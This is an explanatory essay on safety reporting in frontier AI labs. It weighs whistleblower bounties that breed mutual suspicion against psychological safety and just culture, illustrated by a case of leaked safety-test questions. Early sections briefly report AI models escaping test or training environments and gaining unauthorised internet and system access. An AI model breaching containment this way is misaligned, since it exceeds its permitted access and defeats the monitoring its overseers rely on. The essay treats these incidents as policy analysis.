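# Does mutual suspicion help or harm safety reporting in AI labs?

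## What AI labs need to hear from their staff

Safety reporting in an AI lab means staff passing on what they know about mistakes, dangers and wrongdoing in the development of AI models. It matters most at the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. People who want more reporting disagree about how to get it. Some propose large bounties for anyone who exposes dangerous AI development. They expect lab staff to stop trusting one another once any colleague might claim the money, and they see this as a benefit because dangerous work is hard to do in secret among people who suspect each other. Others argue that staff admit mistakes and voice doubts only when they don't fear colleagues or managers, so a lab full of suspicion hears less about its own problems.

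Mutual suspicion would matter less if outsiders could see what goes on inside a lab, but mostly they cannot. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, describe an information deficit between industry and government, and point out that early drafts of the European Union's AI Act contained nothing on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. Inside the company, the people who train and test the models are usually the first to notice trouble. Employees "see AI's risks first", write Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, and the National Whistleblower Center, in *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, puts them "in the best position to understand these risks". Both are campaigning for new legal protections and have reason to stress the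 point, but it hardly depends on their word, because only employees and a few invited evaluators see a model before its release.

In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of the environment used to test its hacking skills and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Koch and two other advocates for AI whistleblowers complain in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that OpenAI disclosed the breach only after Hugging Face had announced it, and kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked". Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The three dispute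 the company's account and warn that the firings may have a "chilling" effect on other employees (Dent, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, 2026).

### Near misses, evaluation failures and alignment concerns

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, by luck or because it was caught just in time. OpenAI had one on 20 September 2026, while training an agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, to search the web. The agent was supposed to have access only to a stored offline copy, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service on the live internet, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). In its safety case, the argument for why the work was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would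 detect any attempt that succeeded. The company stopped the run and paused other training and testing of its most capable models. It resumed in October after tightening security and barring internet access when training these models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

A lab can learn as much from a near miss as from an accident, with far less harm. But a near miss leaves no one injured to complain, so outsiders seldom learn of it unless an insider tells them. In 2024 Kolt and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 2,000 reports, covered only tangible harms from systems already in use and did not track near misses. In a guide to incident reporting, Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of experts in which 96% of 51 respondents agreed, most of them strongly, that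 labs should report accidents and near misses to government bodies and to other labs. Labs can do this only if their staff tell them what happened.

An evaluation failure is a test of an AI model that somebody ran wrongly or misread, or that gave a false assurance of safety. OpenAI's published account of the Hugging Face breach prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic found three incidents in which its Claude models had reached the internet during cybersecurity evaluations and gained unauthorised access, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). These were containment failures, because the tests should have measured the models' abilities without letting them use those abilities on anyone. A false assurance can be even harder to spot, because a model that wrongly passes a test gets the same satisfactory score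 as one that deserves to pass.

An alignment concern is a staff member's worry that a model is pursuing, or may come to pursue, aims its developers did not intend. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who had seen, before July, that the model under test might break out of its environment. The employee would have had no incident to describe and probably no broken rule to cite, only a judgement formed from working with the model. Such judgements are often vague and sometimes wrong, and people hesitate to put them in writing. Many of the most serious risks from frontier AI are also not yet illegal, so laws that protect people who report lawbreaking may not cover a person who reports a danger.

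### Errors and violations

How a lab learns of a problem depends largely on how many people know about it. An error is an unintended mistake, and often only the person who made it knows about it at first. If that person says nothing, no colleague can report it. A violation is a knowing breach of a law or safety rule. Usually several people know about it and keep quiet, and any one of them could expose it.

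*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026) gives examples of violations that an outside evaluator might come across at a lab. The lab might report its test results selectively or misrepresent them to a regulator. It might design an evaluation that predictably understates what the model can do, or deploy a model after its evaluations have shown substantial risks. It is hard to do any of this alone, because one person runs the test, another writes it up, and someone more senior approves the release. Each of them knows at least part of what happened.

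A problem is harder to keep hidden when more people know about it. Suppose that each person who knows keeps quiet with probability *p*, independently of the others. If *n* people know, the problem stays hidden with probability *p* to the power *n*. With *p* at 0.9, a problem known to one person stays hidden 90% of the time, and a problem known to ten people about 35% of the time. Real colleagues take cues from each other and may fear the same boss, so ten of them can be much more likely to stay silent than the formula suggests. Still, a lab needs only one of the ten to report a violation, whereas to hear about an error it has to persuade one particular person, who is often the one with the most to lose.

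Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI fired, describes an error of this sort. Koch relates her account that she accidentally opened an executive's email, which a mistake by the company's IT staff had left available to her, and reported this within minutes. OpenAI says that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", which they deny. If her account is right, the company learned of the accident quickly because she volunteered it. The company might also have discovered it from an access log, but could not have told from the log entry alone whether she had opened the email by accident or was snooping.

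The two definitions include the words "often" and "usually" because both have exceptions. A dozen engineers may have read the faulty line of code, and one executive can falsify a figure alone. Alignment concerns fit neither category well, since someone may raise one about a model when nobody has yet made a mistake or broken a rule.

### The leaked test questions

Suppose a lab has a safety evaluation of several hundred questions. Some are requests for help with something dangerous, such as making a weapon, and a model passes if it refuses those and answers the harmless ones. The result is informative only if the model was not trained on the questions, so the lab filters them out of its training data. The newest model passes, and the lab prepares to release it.

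An engineer looking through the training data for another reason finds safety test questions and their approved answers, which the filter should have removed. Nobody else has noticed. A model trained on the answers may pass the test by reproducing them. It may still be safe, but the evaluation the lab is relying on now gives very little reason to think so, because nobody knows how the model would respond to a dangerous request in unfamiliar words.

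This is an evaluation failure caused by an error, which may be the engineer's own or that of the colleague who wrote the filter. The engineer alone decides whether the lab finds out. If the engineer reports it, someone must write new questions, test the model again and perhaps retrain it, which delays the release. People will also have to discuss whose filter failed. The engineer may be tempted to quietly remove the questions from the next model's data and let the present result stand. That would prevent the same error next time, but the lab would still be wrong about the model it is about to release.

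The case changes if the engineer tells a manager, and the manager and two other colleagues decide to release the model based on the old result, knowing that this breaks the lab's safety rules. The error has then become a deliberate violation by three people, and any of the four who know about it could expose it.

### Where a report can go

An internal report is one made inside the company, to a manager, safety team, hotline or board. A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger, whether inside the company or to a regulator, a legislator or the press. People probably first raise most problems less formally, by asking a colleague a question.

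| Route | What it is good for | Where it may fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | A quick check on whether the problem is real | Has no power to hold up a release |
| Manager | Can stop work and assign people to fix the fault | May be responsible for the deadline, or for the fault |
| Safety team | Can judge a technical worry and connect it with others like it | May advise without being able to decide |
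| Hotline | Takes reports about managers, often without a name | Follow-up is awkward, and technical detail can give the reporter away |
| Board | Can overrule the chief executive | Sits far from the technical work |
| Regulator or legislator | Can investigate the company from outside | Needs expertise, legal powers and time |
| Press | Can bring public pressure when other routes have failed | Cannot repair anything, and may spread dangerous details |

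The first three routes suit the engineer with the leaked questions because the remedy is a new test, which people inside the lab can run soonest. If the manager has already decided to release the model anyway, the engineer needs a route that bypasses the manager.

According to Kolt and colleagues, a government body that receives safety information must be able to keep it secure, understand it, have the authority and resources to act on it, and be independent enough to act impartially. The same list is a rough guide to the internal routes. A manager usually understands the information and has the authority to act on it, but isn't independent. Journalists are independent but have no authority over the lab. A well-equipped regulator could consult experts in national security or public health, ask the lab for more information, and request further evaluations or run them itself. If the information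 reaches other developers, they can check their own models for the same fault, as Anthropic did after the Hugging Face breach.

Some of these routes are recent. Since the start of 2026, California has required certain AI companies to set up anonymous reporting channels, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. In September, New York began seeking complaints from employees of AI companies that may be skirting state law, as Clark (2026) reported in *New York wants AI whistleblowers to reach out*. The press remains the riskiest choice. The main federal bill on AI whistleblowers would protect reports to supervisors, regulators, the Attorney General and Congress. Gitau and colleagues want it to cover public disclosure too, when other routes have failed or are futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. Besides the legal risk,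 Stein-Perlman and colleagues warn that publicising a security threat before anyone has fixed it is itself dangerous.

### Paying, protecting and watching

A route is of no use if nobody takes it, and there are three main approaches to getting people to do so. One is to pay them to inform. A bounty, in this sense, is money paid to a person whose information leads to a proven violation; under a fine-insured bounty, the most far-reaching version, the money comes from the offender's fine. (A bug bounty is something else: it pays people for finding flaws in software or in a model, without accusing anyone.)

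Labs can also make it safe to speak up by assuring staff that they will not lose their jobs or standing over an honest report. This approach draws on research into psychological safety, a team's shared belief that nobody will be punished for speaking up, and on just culture, a rule for responding to mishaps by punishing recklessness but not honest mistakes.

The remaining approach is surveillance, or monitoring staff to learn what they would not volunteer. A lab can use monitoring software, leak investigations or staff who inform on their colleagues. It can also combine the approaches, and most large companies already monitor their staff to some extent.

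As of early December 2026, no bounty for exposing dangerous AI development appears to be in force anywhere. The federal proposals for AI whistleblowers concentrate on protection. The remedies Gitau and colleagues list for the main bill include reinstatement and double back pay for people who suffer retaliation, but no reward for the information itself. In a broader draft law, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Rep. Obernolte's office, 2026), the relevant section is headed "Anti-retaliation protection for AI whistleblowers". Bounties do exist in other fields. The US Justice Department announced a new programme in October, but it covers certain healthcare offences and fraud related to government programmes, according to *New $25 million whistleblower program promises big payouts sooner, DOJ says* (Viviani, 2026).

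The closest thing to an AI bounty is the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which passed the US Senate in May 2026. *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, explains that the act would give people who report illegal exports of advanced chips 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines. It is modelled on an existing programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. In June the bill was still pending in the House, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026). Even if it becomes law, it will not reward a lab employee who exposes a rigged safety test, because it covers only chip smuggling.

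## The case for suspicion: paying colleagues to expose dangerous work

The fine-insured bounty, the scheme that would pay an employee the most for exposing dangerous work, began as a plan for catching ordinary criminals. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, set it out in January 2018 in *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He proposed a large cash reward for anyone who could prove an offence, whoever had committed it, partly to break the "blue wall of silence" that police officers keep about each other's offences. Andrew Quinn has since proposed using these bounties to get people working on dangerous AI to speak out, in essays from 2022 onwards, a report of April 2025 and a website called Extinction Bounties.

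### How a fine-insured bounty works

Hanson would still have legislatures define crimes and courts decide who is guilty, but he would change how society catches and punishes offenders. The state would set a fine for each offence, and the fine would replace prison in nearly every case. *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, his 2019 follow-up essay, also on Overcoming Bias, sets the fine at the harm done by one more offence of that kind, divided by the chance of catching it, plus the cost of enforcement. If dumping a truckload of chemicals does $1 million of damage and one dumper in four gets caught, the fine is $4 million plus enforcement costs. Although three in four dumpers pay nothing, on average dumpers pay for the damage they do.

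The state also sets a bounty for the first person to convince a court that someone is guilty. The bounty gives others a reason to detect offences, while the fine, which Hanson expects to be much larger, gives people a reason to prevent them. He suggests the bounty could grow with the time since the offence, so that easy cases cost little and someone eventually pursues the hard ones.

Few people could pay fines this large, so everyone must carry at least a few million dollars of insurance, and the insurer pays the fine. Going without insurance is the one crime that might still need a punishment other than a fine. Clients and insurers can agree on almost any terms. In his slides *Privatizing Crime Detecting & Enforcing*, Hanson notes that a contract might include a curfew or let the insurer look at the client's email and bank records.

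Anyone may then compete for the bounties. Bounty hunters pay for their own investigations, earn nothing if they fail in court, and are liable for any harm they cause in the process. No hunter can promise an offender lasting silence, because any of the many others may find the same evidence.

Parts of this idea are old. England relied for centuries on bounties for convicting offenders, and split many fines between the Crown and the enforcer, before gradually giving up the system in the nineteenth century (Landes and Posner, *The Private Enforcement of Law*, 1974). Landes and Posner were responding to the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler, who had proposed that private enforcers keep the whole fine. They showed that this would lead to too much enforcement. A state can save on policing by catching few offenders and fining them heavily, but if private enforcers keep the fines, heavier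 fines will lead them to spend more on catching offenders. Hanson's bounty avoids this because it is smaller than the fine and set separately, so the state can raise the fine without attracting more bounty hunters. But the offender then stands to lose more than the hunter would gain, which makes room for blackmail.

### Applying it to AI

Quinn assumes that aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, is almost certainly impossible (Extinction Bounties' *Background Assumptions about Frontier AI Development*). He therefore wants to stop people from building one, and has little interest in helping them build it more carefully. He considers Hanson's full scheme too strong for everyday offences, where people want the police to have the discretion to let them off with a warning. Extinction Bounties reserves it for the few technologies that could end civilisation.

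Extinction Bounties' *The Hook* introduces the mechanism with the example of a $1,000 fine for dropping a sweet wrapper, payable to whoever reports it first. People soon stop littering in front of strangers, and then in front of friends. Others put up $50 cameras to catch litterers, because a single fine pays for the camera many times over. Litterers now have to worry that anyone might report them, even though the government has hired nobody to enforce the fine.

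For AI, the offence would be developing a model more powerful than today's. Existing models and products built on them would generally be allowed. Extinction Bounties' *How large should an extinction bounty be?* applies Hanson's formula and gets an impossibly large sum. With 8.2 billion people alive and each life valued at $10 million, even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to $82 billion of expected harm. Quinn instead proposes a sum large enough to make a talented person choose another career, such as $1 million per person, and would let bounty hunters claim again for each further day of work. A lab whose 1,000 staff kept working would owe $1 billion a day.

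Quinn differs from Hanson in other ways. In *What if someone cannot pay an extinction bounty they are guilty for?*, on Extinction Bounties, he is undecided about making insurance compulsory and would jail people who could not pay. In *Compare and Contrast*, on the same site, he puts the bounty at close to 100% of the fine, although an example elsewhere on the site puts it at a fifth of the fine.

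Extinction Bounties' *The Goal* says that with so much money on offer, labs would "become environments of extreme scrutiny and suspicion", where a co-worker, an intern or the boss might be secretly collecting evidence. Quinn presents this as an advantage and concludes that it would create a culture of safety.

He argues, roughly, that building a frontier model takes a lot of hardware and many specialists, so many people will know or guess what is going on. Each of them could become rich by exposing it. The project's leaders therefore cannot rely on anyone's silence, and hiding the work becomes difficult and unreliable. People who can't hide an offence can avoid the fine only by not committing it, and it helps if they can prove that they haven't. He concludes that caution and openness become the safest course even for someone who cares nothing about the danger.

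This argument is strong when the people in charge are determined to break the rules. Quinn likens companies that gamble with human survival to organised crime, which lasts by enforcing a code of silence. Appeals to conscience or good management would achieve little in such a company. A bounty needs only one person who wants the money, and it works even if the company's leaders have corrupted every internal reporting channel. But Quinn predicts a culture in which people obey a rule because they expect to be caught, which doesn't mean they would also tell each other about their mistakes.

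### The chance that somebody talks

If *p* now stands for the chance that each of *n* people independently informs on a banned project, the chance that everyone keeps quiet is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of exposure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| People who know | Chance of exposure if each informs with probability 1% | If each informs with probability 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
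| 30 | 26% | 60% |
| 100 | 63% | 95% |

Quinn's April 2025 report misprints the formula as 1 − *p*^*n*. That version gives two people who each have a 1% chance of informing a 99.99% chance of exposing the project, when the correct figure is about 2%.

The correct formula still supports his main point, that a large conspiracy can fail even if nearly everyone in it is loyal. Extinction Bounties' *The Gist* describes this as a prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which they would all do best if everyone kept quiet, but each is tempted to betray the rest. It concludes that large criminal enterprises would be "virtually doomed to fail".

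That conclusion depends on people deciding independently, which colleagues often don't. If 100 people form 10 blocs and everyone in a bloc acts the same way, only 10 decisions are independent. At *p* = 3%, the chance of exposure falls from 95% to 26%, the same as for a project with 10 people. Or suppose that half of all labs hire only true believers, who never inform, while in the other half each person has a 6% chance of informing. The average is still 3%, but about half of all 100-person projects would stay secret.

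In Quinn's own illustration, a story on the site, a drug dealer learns that the police will pay $100,000 for each conviction. He and his two runners agree to hand over their records as a bloc. Their evidence convicts 17 other people and earns them $1.7 million. When people act together, a project therefore has fewer chances of being exposed, but they may bring better evidence when they come forward.

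A bounty might also break up the blocs. Only the first informer collects, so anyone who suspects that a colleague is about to talk has a reason to talk first. Suspicion itself could therefore expose a project by raising *p*, perhaps very quickly once a rumour starts. How much it would raise *p* in a frontier lab is unknown, and the numbers in the table are only illustrations. The site cites large payouts under existing American reward programmes as precedents, but a list of successful informers doesn't show how many others kept quiet.

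A lab's leaders could respond by telling fewer people what the project is for. If only 10 of the 100 understand its purpose, the chance of exposure at *p* = 3% is again 26%. Large purchases of computer chips would remain hard to hide, and dividing up the work would slow it down, which Quinn would welcome. But in a lab doing permitted work, the same precaution would leave fewer people able to spot a mistake.

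### Confession and insurance

Quinn also wants offenders to turn themselves in. If the bounty is nearly as large as the fine, someone who confesses before anyone reports them pays the fine and gets almost all of it back. With a fine of $50 million and a bounty of only $10 million, confessing would cost $40 million. Confessing also stops anyone else from collecting a bounty for the same offence. Hanson would instead reduce the fine for offenders who come forward quickly and pay no bounty to anyone.

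Even in Quinn's version, confession makes sense only "once", according to *What About Turning Yourself In?* on Extinction Bounties. The person then has a record, which raises insurance premiums. Someone who confesses to an extinction-level offence should expect never to work in the field again, because their premiums would be much higher for any company that hired them. This suits Quinn, who wants such people to leave the field, but it would be a harsh penalty for an engineer whose only offence was a mistake.

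Insurers would do much of the daily enforcement. They would vet people before selling them a policy, then audit them and raise their premiums at any sign of danger. Extinction Bounties' *The Forward* expects insurers to ask for detailed logs and live data from clients' systems. Clients with nothing to hide would agree in order to get a lower premium, so anyone who refused would be grouped with people who did have something to hide, and would pay more. Extinction Bounties' *But Who Would Insure a Criminal?* says that if an insurer dropped a client, bounty hunters would take that as a sign to investigate. Staff would thus live with surveillance as well as the risk that a colleague would inform on them.

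Insurers have played a similar role before. Fire insurers in eighteenth-century Philadelphia encouraged people to build in brick and spread fire-prevention practices, as LawAI, a think tank, points out. It is less certain that insurers would take on this business. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that traditional insurance cannot handle the extreme risks of frontier AI, and proposes catastrophe bonds to cover the gap. That argument is about the cost of a disaster, which has no obvious limit, whereas a legislature could cap a fine. But insurers prefer risks that don't lead to many claims at once, and a conviction for a banned training run could bring fines for everyone who worked on it. Insurers might refuse to cover anyone near frontier AI, which Quinn would probably count as a success.

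*The Forward* also includes a story about what an insurer might do with safety information. A scientist named Dr Lee applies for insurance before joining a biotechnology company. The underwriter privately shows Dr Lee evidence that the company is cutting corners at a site where a leak could pollute 200 acres of farmland. The insurer bought the evidence from a tipster but has not told the authorities, because its case is incomplete and pursuing a bounty is hard work. The company later goes bankrupt because nobody can get affordable insurance to work there. The insurer's executives are then rumoured to have sold the evidence back to the founder for much more than they paid. The scheme works in that the dangerous plant never opens, but the public and other companies learn nothing about what went wrong.

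### Blackmail, false tips and lost research

Collusion is one of three problems Quinn discusses in Extinction Bounties' *The Catches*. In his example, a bounty hunter discovers a lab secretly training a dangerous model. The fine would be $50 million and the bounty $10 million, so the lab offers the hunter $15 million to keep quiet. The hunter makes an extra $5 million and the lab saves $35 million. Any payment between $10 million and $50 million would suit both of them better than a conviction.

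Hanson gives several reasons why such deals are harder than they look. The offender can't be sure that nobody else has the evidence. The hunter may be bluffing, or may be recording the conversation to create the missing proof, and can demand more money later. These obstacles matter most when many people know the secret. If six employees could each earn $10 million by informing, the lab would have to pay them more than $60 million in total, which is more than the fine. Bribery is much more practical when only one or two people know.

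Hanson does not think these obstacles are enough when the fine is several times the bounty. In that case he would ban deals between hunters and insurers, along with most contact between them. He is less concerned about amateurs, who come across evidence in their ordinary lives, because they spend little effort hunting for it. Lab employees would be amateurs in this sense. His tolerance is reasonable when the harm is already done and the blackmailer is in effect collecting a fine. Landes and Posner class blackmail as a kind of private law enforcement for this reason. But his tolerance is hard to justify when a dangerous training run continues after the employee has taken the money.

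Paying out nearly the whole fine would remove most of the room for a deal. According to Extinction Bounties' *Intellectual History of Fine-Insured Bounties*, Becker and Stigler argued in 1974 that an enforcer who keeps the fine has no reason to accept a smaller bribe. But such a large bounty would bring back the excessive enforcement that Landes and Posner warned about, and make fabricating evidence more profitable. Quinn can reduce one problem only by making the other worse, and because he gives two figures for the bounty, it is unclear which problem he would choose to reduce.

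Hanson raises a related problem that bears on near misses. A hunter who sees someone about to commit a crime may wait for it to happen and then claim the bounty. Hanson would like hunters to warn the insurer, but they could use such conversations as cover for blackmail. Where the gap between fine and bounty is large, he would leave prevention to insurers. A lab employee in the same position would have a financial reason to let a dangerous project go ahead while collecting evidence. If the technology might do irreversible harm, the delay could be disastrous.

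Quinn answers the problem of false tips by paying a bounty hunter nothing without a conviction. This should deter people who have no evidence and must pay to bring a case. It does less to deter someone who forges a convincing document, because a forgery that succeeds in court earns the full bounty. Hanson's response is to "keep courts skeptical", but he also suggests that a system of competing hunters might do without juries and accept a lower standard of proof, which would make forgery easier. Becker and Stigler had a better safeguard, which was to make an enforcer who lost pay the defendant's legal costs.

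Paying only for proven claims does not stop people from sending in bad ones when doing so takes almost no effort. Curl, a widely used piece of free software, had a bug bounty from April 2019 that paid out over $100,000 for 87 genuine security flaws, according to *AI didn't kill curl's bug bounty. The bounty did*. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, closed the programme in January 2026 after a flood of worthless AI-generated reports. Moussouris (2026), in *The Tyranny of Optimization and the Stability of Automated Governments*, describes the same problem in bug bounties generally, where inexperienced people submit flaws that an AI invented. Suing a lab takes more effort than filling in a form, so the comparison is loose. But the staff of a regulator or court would have to read each accusation before rejecting it, and a lab under investigation would bear costs even if it had done nothing wrong.

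The remaining problem on Quinn's list is that researchers might avoid useful work for fear of accidentally breaking the rules. He acknowledges that this could include AI safety research. He aims to deter recklessness without paralysing responsible research, and Extinction Bounties' *Next Steps* recommends trying the scheme first in fields with clear legal limits and measurable harm. That is sensible, but AI would lack clear limits, because Quinn thinks the definition of the offence should probably be "left a little fuzzy". A vague rule is harder to evade because people can't tell exactly how far they can go without breaking it. But it also deters researchers who are nowhere near breaking it, whom he says he wants to protect.

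### Honest mistakes

Both men designed their schemes for people who hide what they are doing. Hanson says ordinary civil law can usually deal with accidents, because those involved tend to know each other and the victim can sue. Quinn wants to end secret work on banned technology. His argument gives good reason to think suspicion would make such work harder, at least where many people know about it and decide separately whether to talk. It doesn't explain why people who suspect each other would be more willing to admit mistakes. The site asserts that there would be more transparency, but the argument is about proving that you obeyed the rules, not about volunteering bad news. The site also promises that insurers would protect honest clients from "ruinous accusations or rare accidents". Insurance can pay for an accident once it has come to light, but the insurer would then have a reason to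 charge the client more.

Consider again the engineer who finds safety test questions in a model's training data. Suppose the lab's work is legal but a bounty applies to "unsafe development", with no precise definition. The engineer doesn't know whether the faulty test counts as an offence. Telling a colleague would give that colleague evidence to sell, and an email would leave a document for a bounty hunter to find. The engineer could report the problem to the authorities first and hope for the bounty, but that would mean accusing whoever wrote the filter, who may be a friend or even the engineer themselves. It would be easiest to delete the questions and say nothing. Nobody else has noticed them, so there is only one potential informer and the exposure formula doesn't help here.

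The bounty becomes more useful once the engineer has told a manager and the error has become a violation that four people know about. If each of them has a 3% chance of informing, the chance of exposure is only 11%. If a large reward raises each person's chance of informing to 20%, the chance of exposure rises to 59%. The reward can have this effect only because the engineer spoke up in the first place.

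A precise law could reduce the conflict. If it penalised only people who knowingly trained a prohibited model or falsified a safety test, an engineer could report an accidental leak with less fear of a fine. The engineer would still have to trust colleagues not to misrepresent the accident as deliberate. But under a vague law, even a truthful account of the mistake could be grounds for a claim.

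## The case for trust: psychological safety and just culture

People hide mistakes even where nobody pays informers. Edmondson explained in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999) that someone who admits an error or asks for help may look incompetent to the people who decide on promotions, pay rises and projects. An engineer who says nothing about leaked test questions may just want to avoid an embarrassing meeting. The case for trust starts from situations where only the engineer knows about the leak, so the lab has to make admitting a mistake safe enough that the engineer will do it.

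### What psychological safety means

Amy Edmondson, who studies teams at Harvard, defines psychological safety as a shared belief that a team is "safe for interpersonal risk taking". She means social risks, such as asking for help, questioning an assumption or admitting an error. Team members rarely discuss this belief openly. They form it by seeing what happens to people who speak up, so it can differ widely between teams in the same company. An engineer whose team leader mocks mistakes will keep quiet even if the chief executive has promised all staff a fair hearing.

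Edmondson measures psychological safety with seven statements, which team members rate on a seven-point scale from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate". One is "It is safe to take a risk on this team." Others are worded negatively, such as "It is difficult to ask other members of this team for help", so agreeing with them lowers the score. Another is about whether anyone on the team would deliberately undermine the respondent's efforts. Staff in the suspicious lab that Quinn hopes for would struggle to give a reassuring answer to that one.

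Edmondson treats psychological safety as a climate of trust and respect. She distinguishes it from permissiveness and constant good cheer, though people easily confuse it with comfort or low standards. A team leader can insist on repeating every doubtful test without humiliating the person who ran it. Psychological safety also differs from closeness, because members of close groups can be reluctant to disagree with each other. Edmondson treats trust more narrowly, as a person's expectation that others will act in their interests, but she concedes that she could not conclusively distinguish trust from psychological safety with her survey.

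She also expects it to matter more for some kinds of work than others. A team on a machine-paced assembly line has little to gain from discussing its methods, because the task is fixed and faults show up quickly, while a team designing a new product has much more to gain. Training a frontier model is closer to product design, since nobody can list beforehand everything that might go wrong.

### From an error to a lesson

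Before a lab can learn from an error, someone has to notice it, admit it, write it down and share it, and then others have to fix the cause. Distrust can interrupt any of these steps.

Noticing an error often depends on asking for help. An engineer who half recognises some lines in the training data might ask the evaluation team whether they look familiar. If that question could later count as evidence against the engineer, it is safer not to ask, and then nobody learns that there was an error. According to research cited in *Just culture* (Dekker, 2008), fear also takes up attention that people need for their work.

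People find it hard to admit their errors. Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, attributes this to the extra work, doubt that managers will act, a wish to forget the incident and, above all, fear of reprisals against themselves or their colleagues.

People also keep worse records if they expect prosecutors to use them. Dekker relates that after a fatal air crash in New Zealand in 1995, prosecutors obtained the cockpit voice recording, and pilots soon began disabling the recorders on their flights. AI researchers could respond similarly by leaving awkward results out of their notes or discussing problems only in person. That would hamper later investigations, even of problems unrelated to the original fear.

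Sharing mishaps matters because a single one can look like bad luck. Dekker describes an anaesthetist whose drawer held two vials with yellow labels and yellow caps. One contained a drug that paralyses the patient, the other a drug that reverses the paralysis. At the end of an operation he picked up the wrong vial and gave a second dose of the paralysing drug. The patient came to no harm. When he told his colleagues, he found that each of them had made the same mistake and had a near miss. They knew about the danger, but none had spoken out, and the vials were still side by side in the drawer.

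Sharing a report achieves nothing if managers respond by retraining or dismissing one person without fixing the cause. James Reason thinks few things discourage reporting more than seeing no result, so people who see one problem go unfixed are less likely to report the next.

If each of these five steps succeeds with probability *q*, and they are independent, the lab learns its lesson with probability *q*^5. That is 59% when *q* is 0.9 and only 33% when *q* is 0.8. The steps aren't fully independent, because fear of the same manager may affect several of them, but the calculation shows how modest losses of candour can add up. All five steps must succeed for the lab to learn, whereas in the calculation for bounties, one member talking is enough to make a conspiracy fail.

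Silence can also sustain itself. Edmondson found that members of some teams held back their thoughts because they privately worried about how others would react, so they never learned whether their worries were justified. This pattern tended to continue unless someone intervened. Conversely, people who take a small risk and go unpunished are more willing to take another. But trust is easier to lose than to gain. Reason quotes two designers of aviation reporting schemes who warn that disciplining a single person over a report could stop others from coming forward.

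### Deciding whom to punish

A lab that wants people to speak freely must still decide how to respond when someone does something seriously wrong. James Reason, a British psychologist, thinks a "no-blame" culture is neither possible nor desirable, because staff would find it unfair if saboteurs and drunks went unpunished. He proposes a just culture, in which people trust that they can report mistakes and know which behaviour is unacceptable. He estimates from experience, without having counted, that perhaps 90% or more of unsafe acts deserve no blame.

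David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who had worked on aviation safety, adapted the idea for hospitals. His *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"* (2001) described four overlapping "evils": human error, negligence, recklessness and knowing violations of rules. By the time of PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), he had reduced them to three kinds of behaviour.

| Behaviour | What it means | Example | Response |
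|---|---|---|---|
| Human error | The person did something they did not intend | A driver drifts over the speed limit without noticing | Console the person and fix whatever made the error likely |
| At-risk behaviour | The person took a shortcut that seemed safe or justified | A nurse skips an identity check on a familiar patient | Coach the person and remove the reason for the shortcut |
| Reckless behaviour | The person chose to ignore a serious and unjustified danger to others | A driver sets off drunk | Punish the person |

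Marx wants managers to judge people's choices, whatever the outcome. He cites a Texas hospital that gave nurses penalty points for medication errors. An error that did no harm earned 5 points for its outcome, and one that killed the patient earned 70. A nurse whose total exceeded 55 could lose their job. A drunk nurse whose error did no harm could therefore keep working, while a sober nurse could be fired for an honest mistake that killed a patient. A lab that judged by results would likewise overlook a reckless researcher until there was an accident.

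Reason separates error from misconduct by asking whether the person intended the harm, whether they had been drinking or taking drugs, and whether they knowingly broke a safety procedure that people could actually follow. If the answers don't settle the matter, he applies Neil Johnston's substitution test and considers what a competent peer with similar training and experience would have done in the same situation, knowing only what the person knew at the time. If the peer would probably have done the same, blame serves no purpose. Reason also suggests asking real colleagues whether they could be sure of not making the same mistake.

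Failing the test does not prove that someone is to blame. A technician's faulty wiring contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster in London in 1988. A properly trained technician would probably have done better, but this one was largely self-taught and had picked up bad habits without adequate supervision. Reason puts most of the blame on the system that left a hardworking man to teach himself.

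### Three versions of the leaked questions

Suppose first that the engineer who found the safety questions in the training data had also written the filter and mistyped one file name. Colleagues admit they could easily have made the same mistake. This is human error, so the manager reassures the engineer and arranges a new test, and the lab adds an automatic check for missing files. If the engineer keeps making such slips, Reason would suggest more training or a different job, but still no punishment.

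Now suppose the lab's rules require staff to compare all new training data with the test questions. The comparison takes a day, so everyone on the team checks a small sample instead. The engineer did the same and missed the leak. The engineer knowingly broke a safety rule, which is technically a violation, but Marx would call it at-risk behaviour because the engineer believed the sample was good enough. The right response is to explain why it wasn't, and to make the full check quicker or allow more time for it. The rest of the team needs the same coaching, as does any manager whose deadlines encouraged the shortcut.

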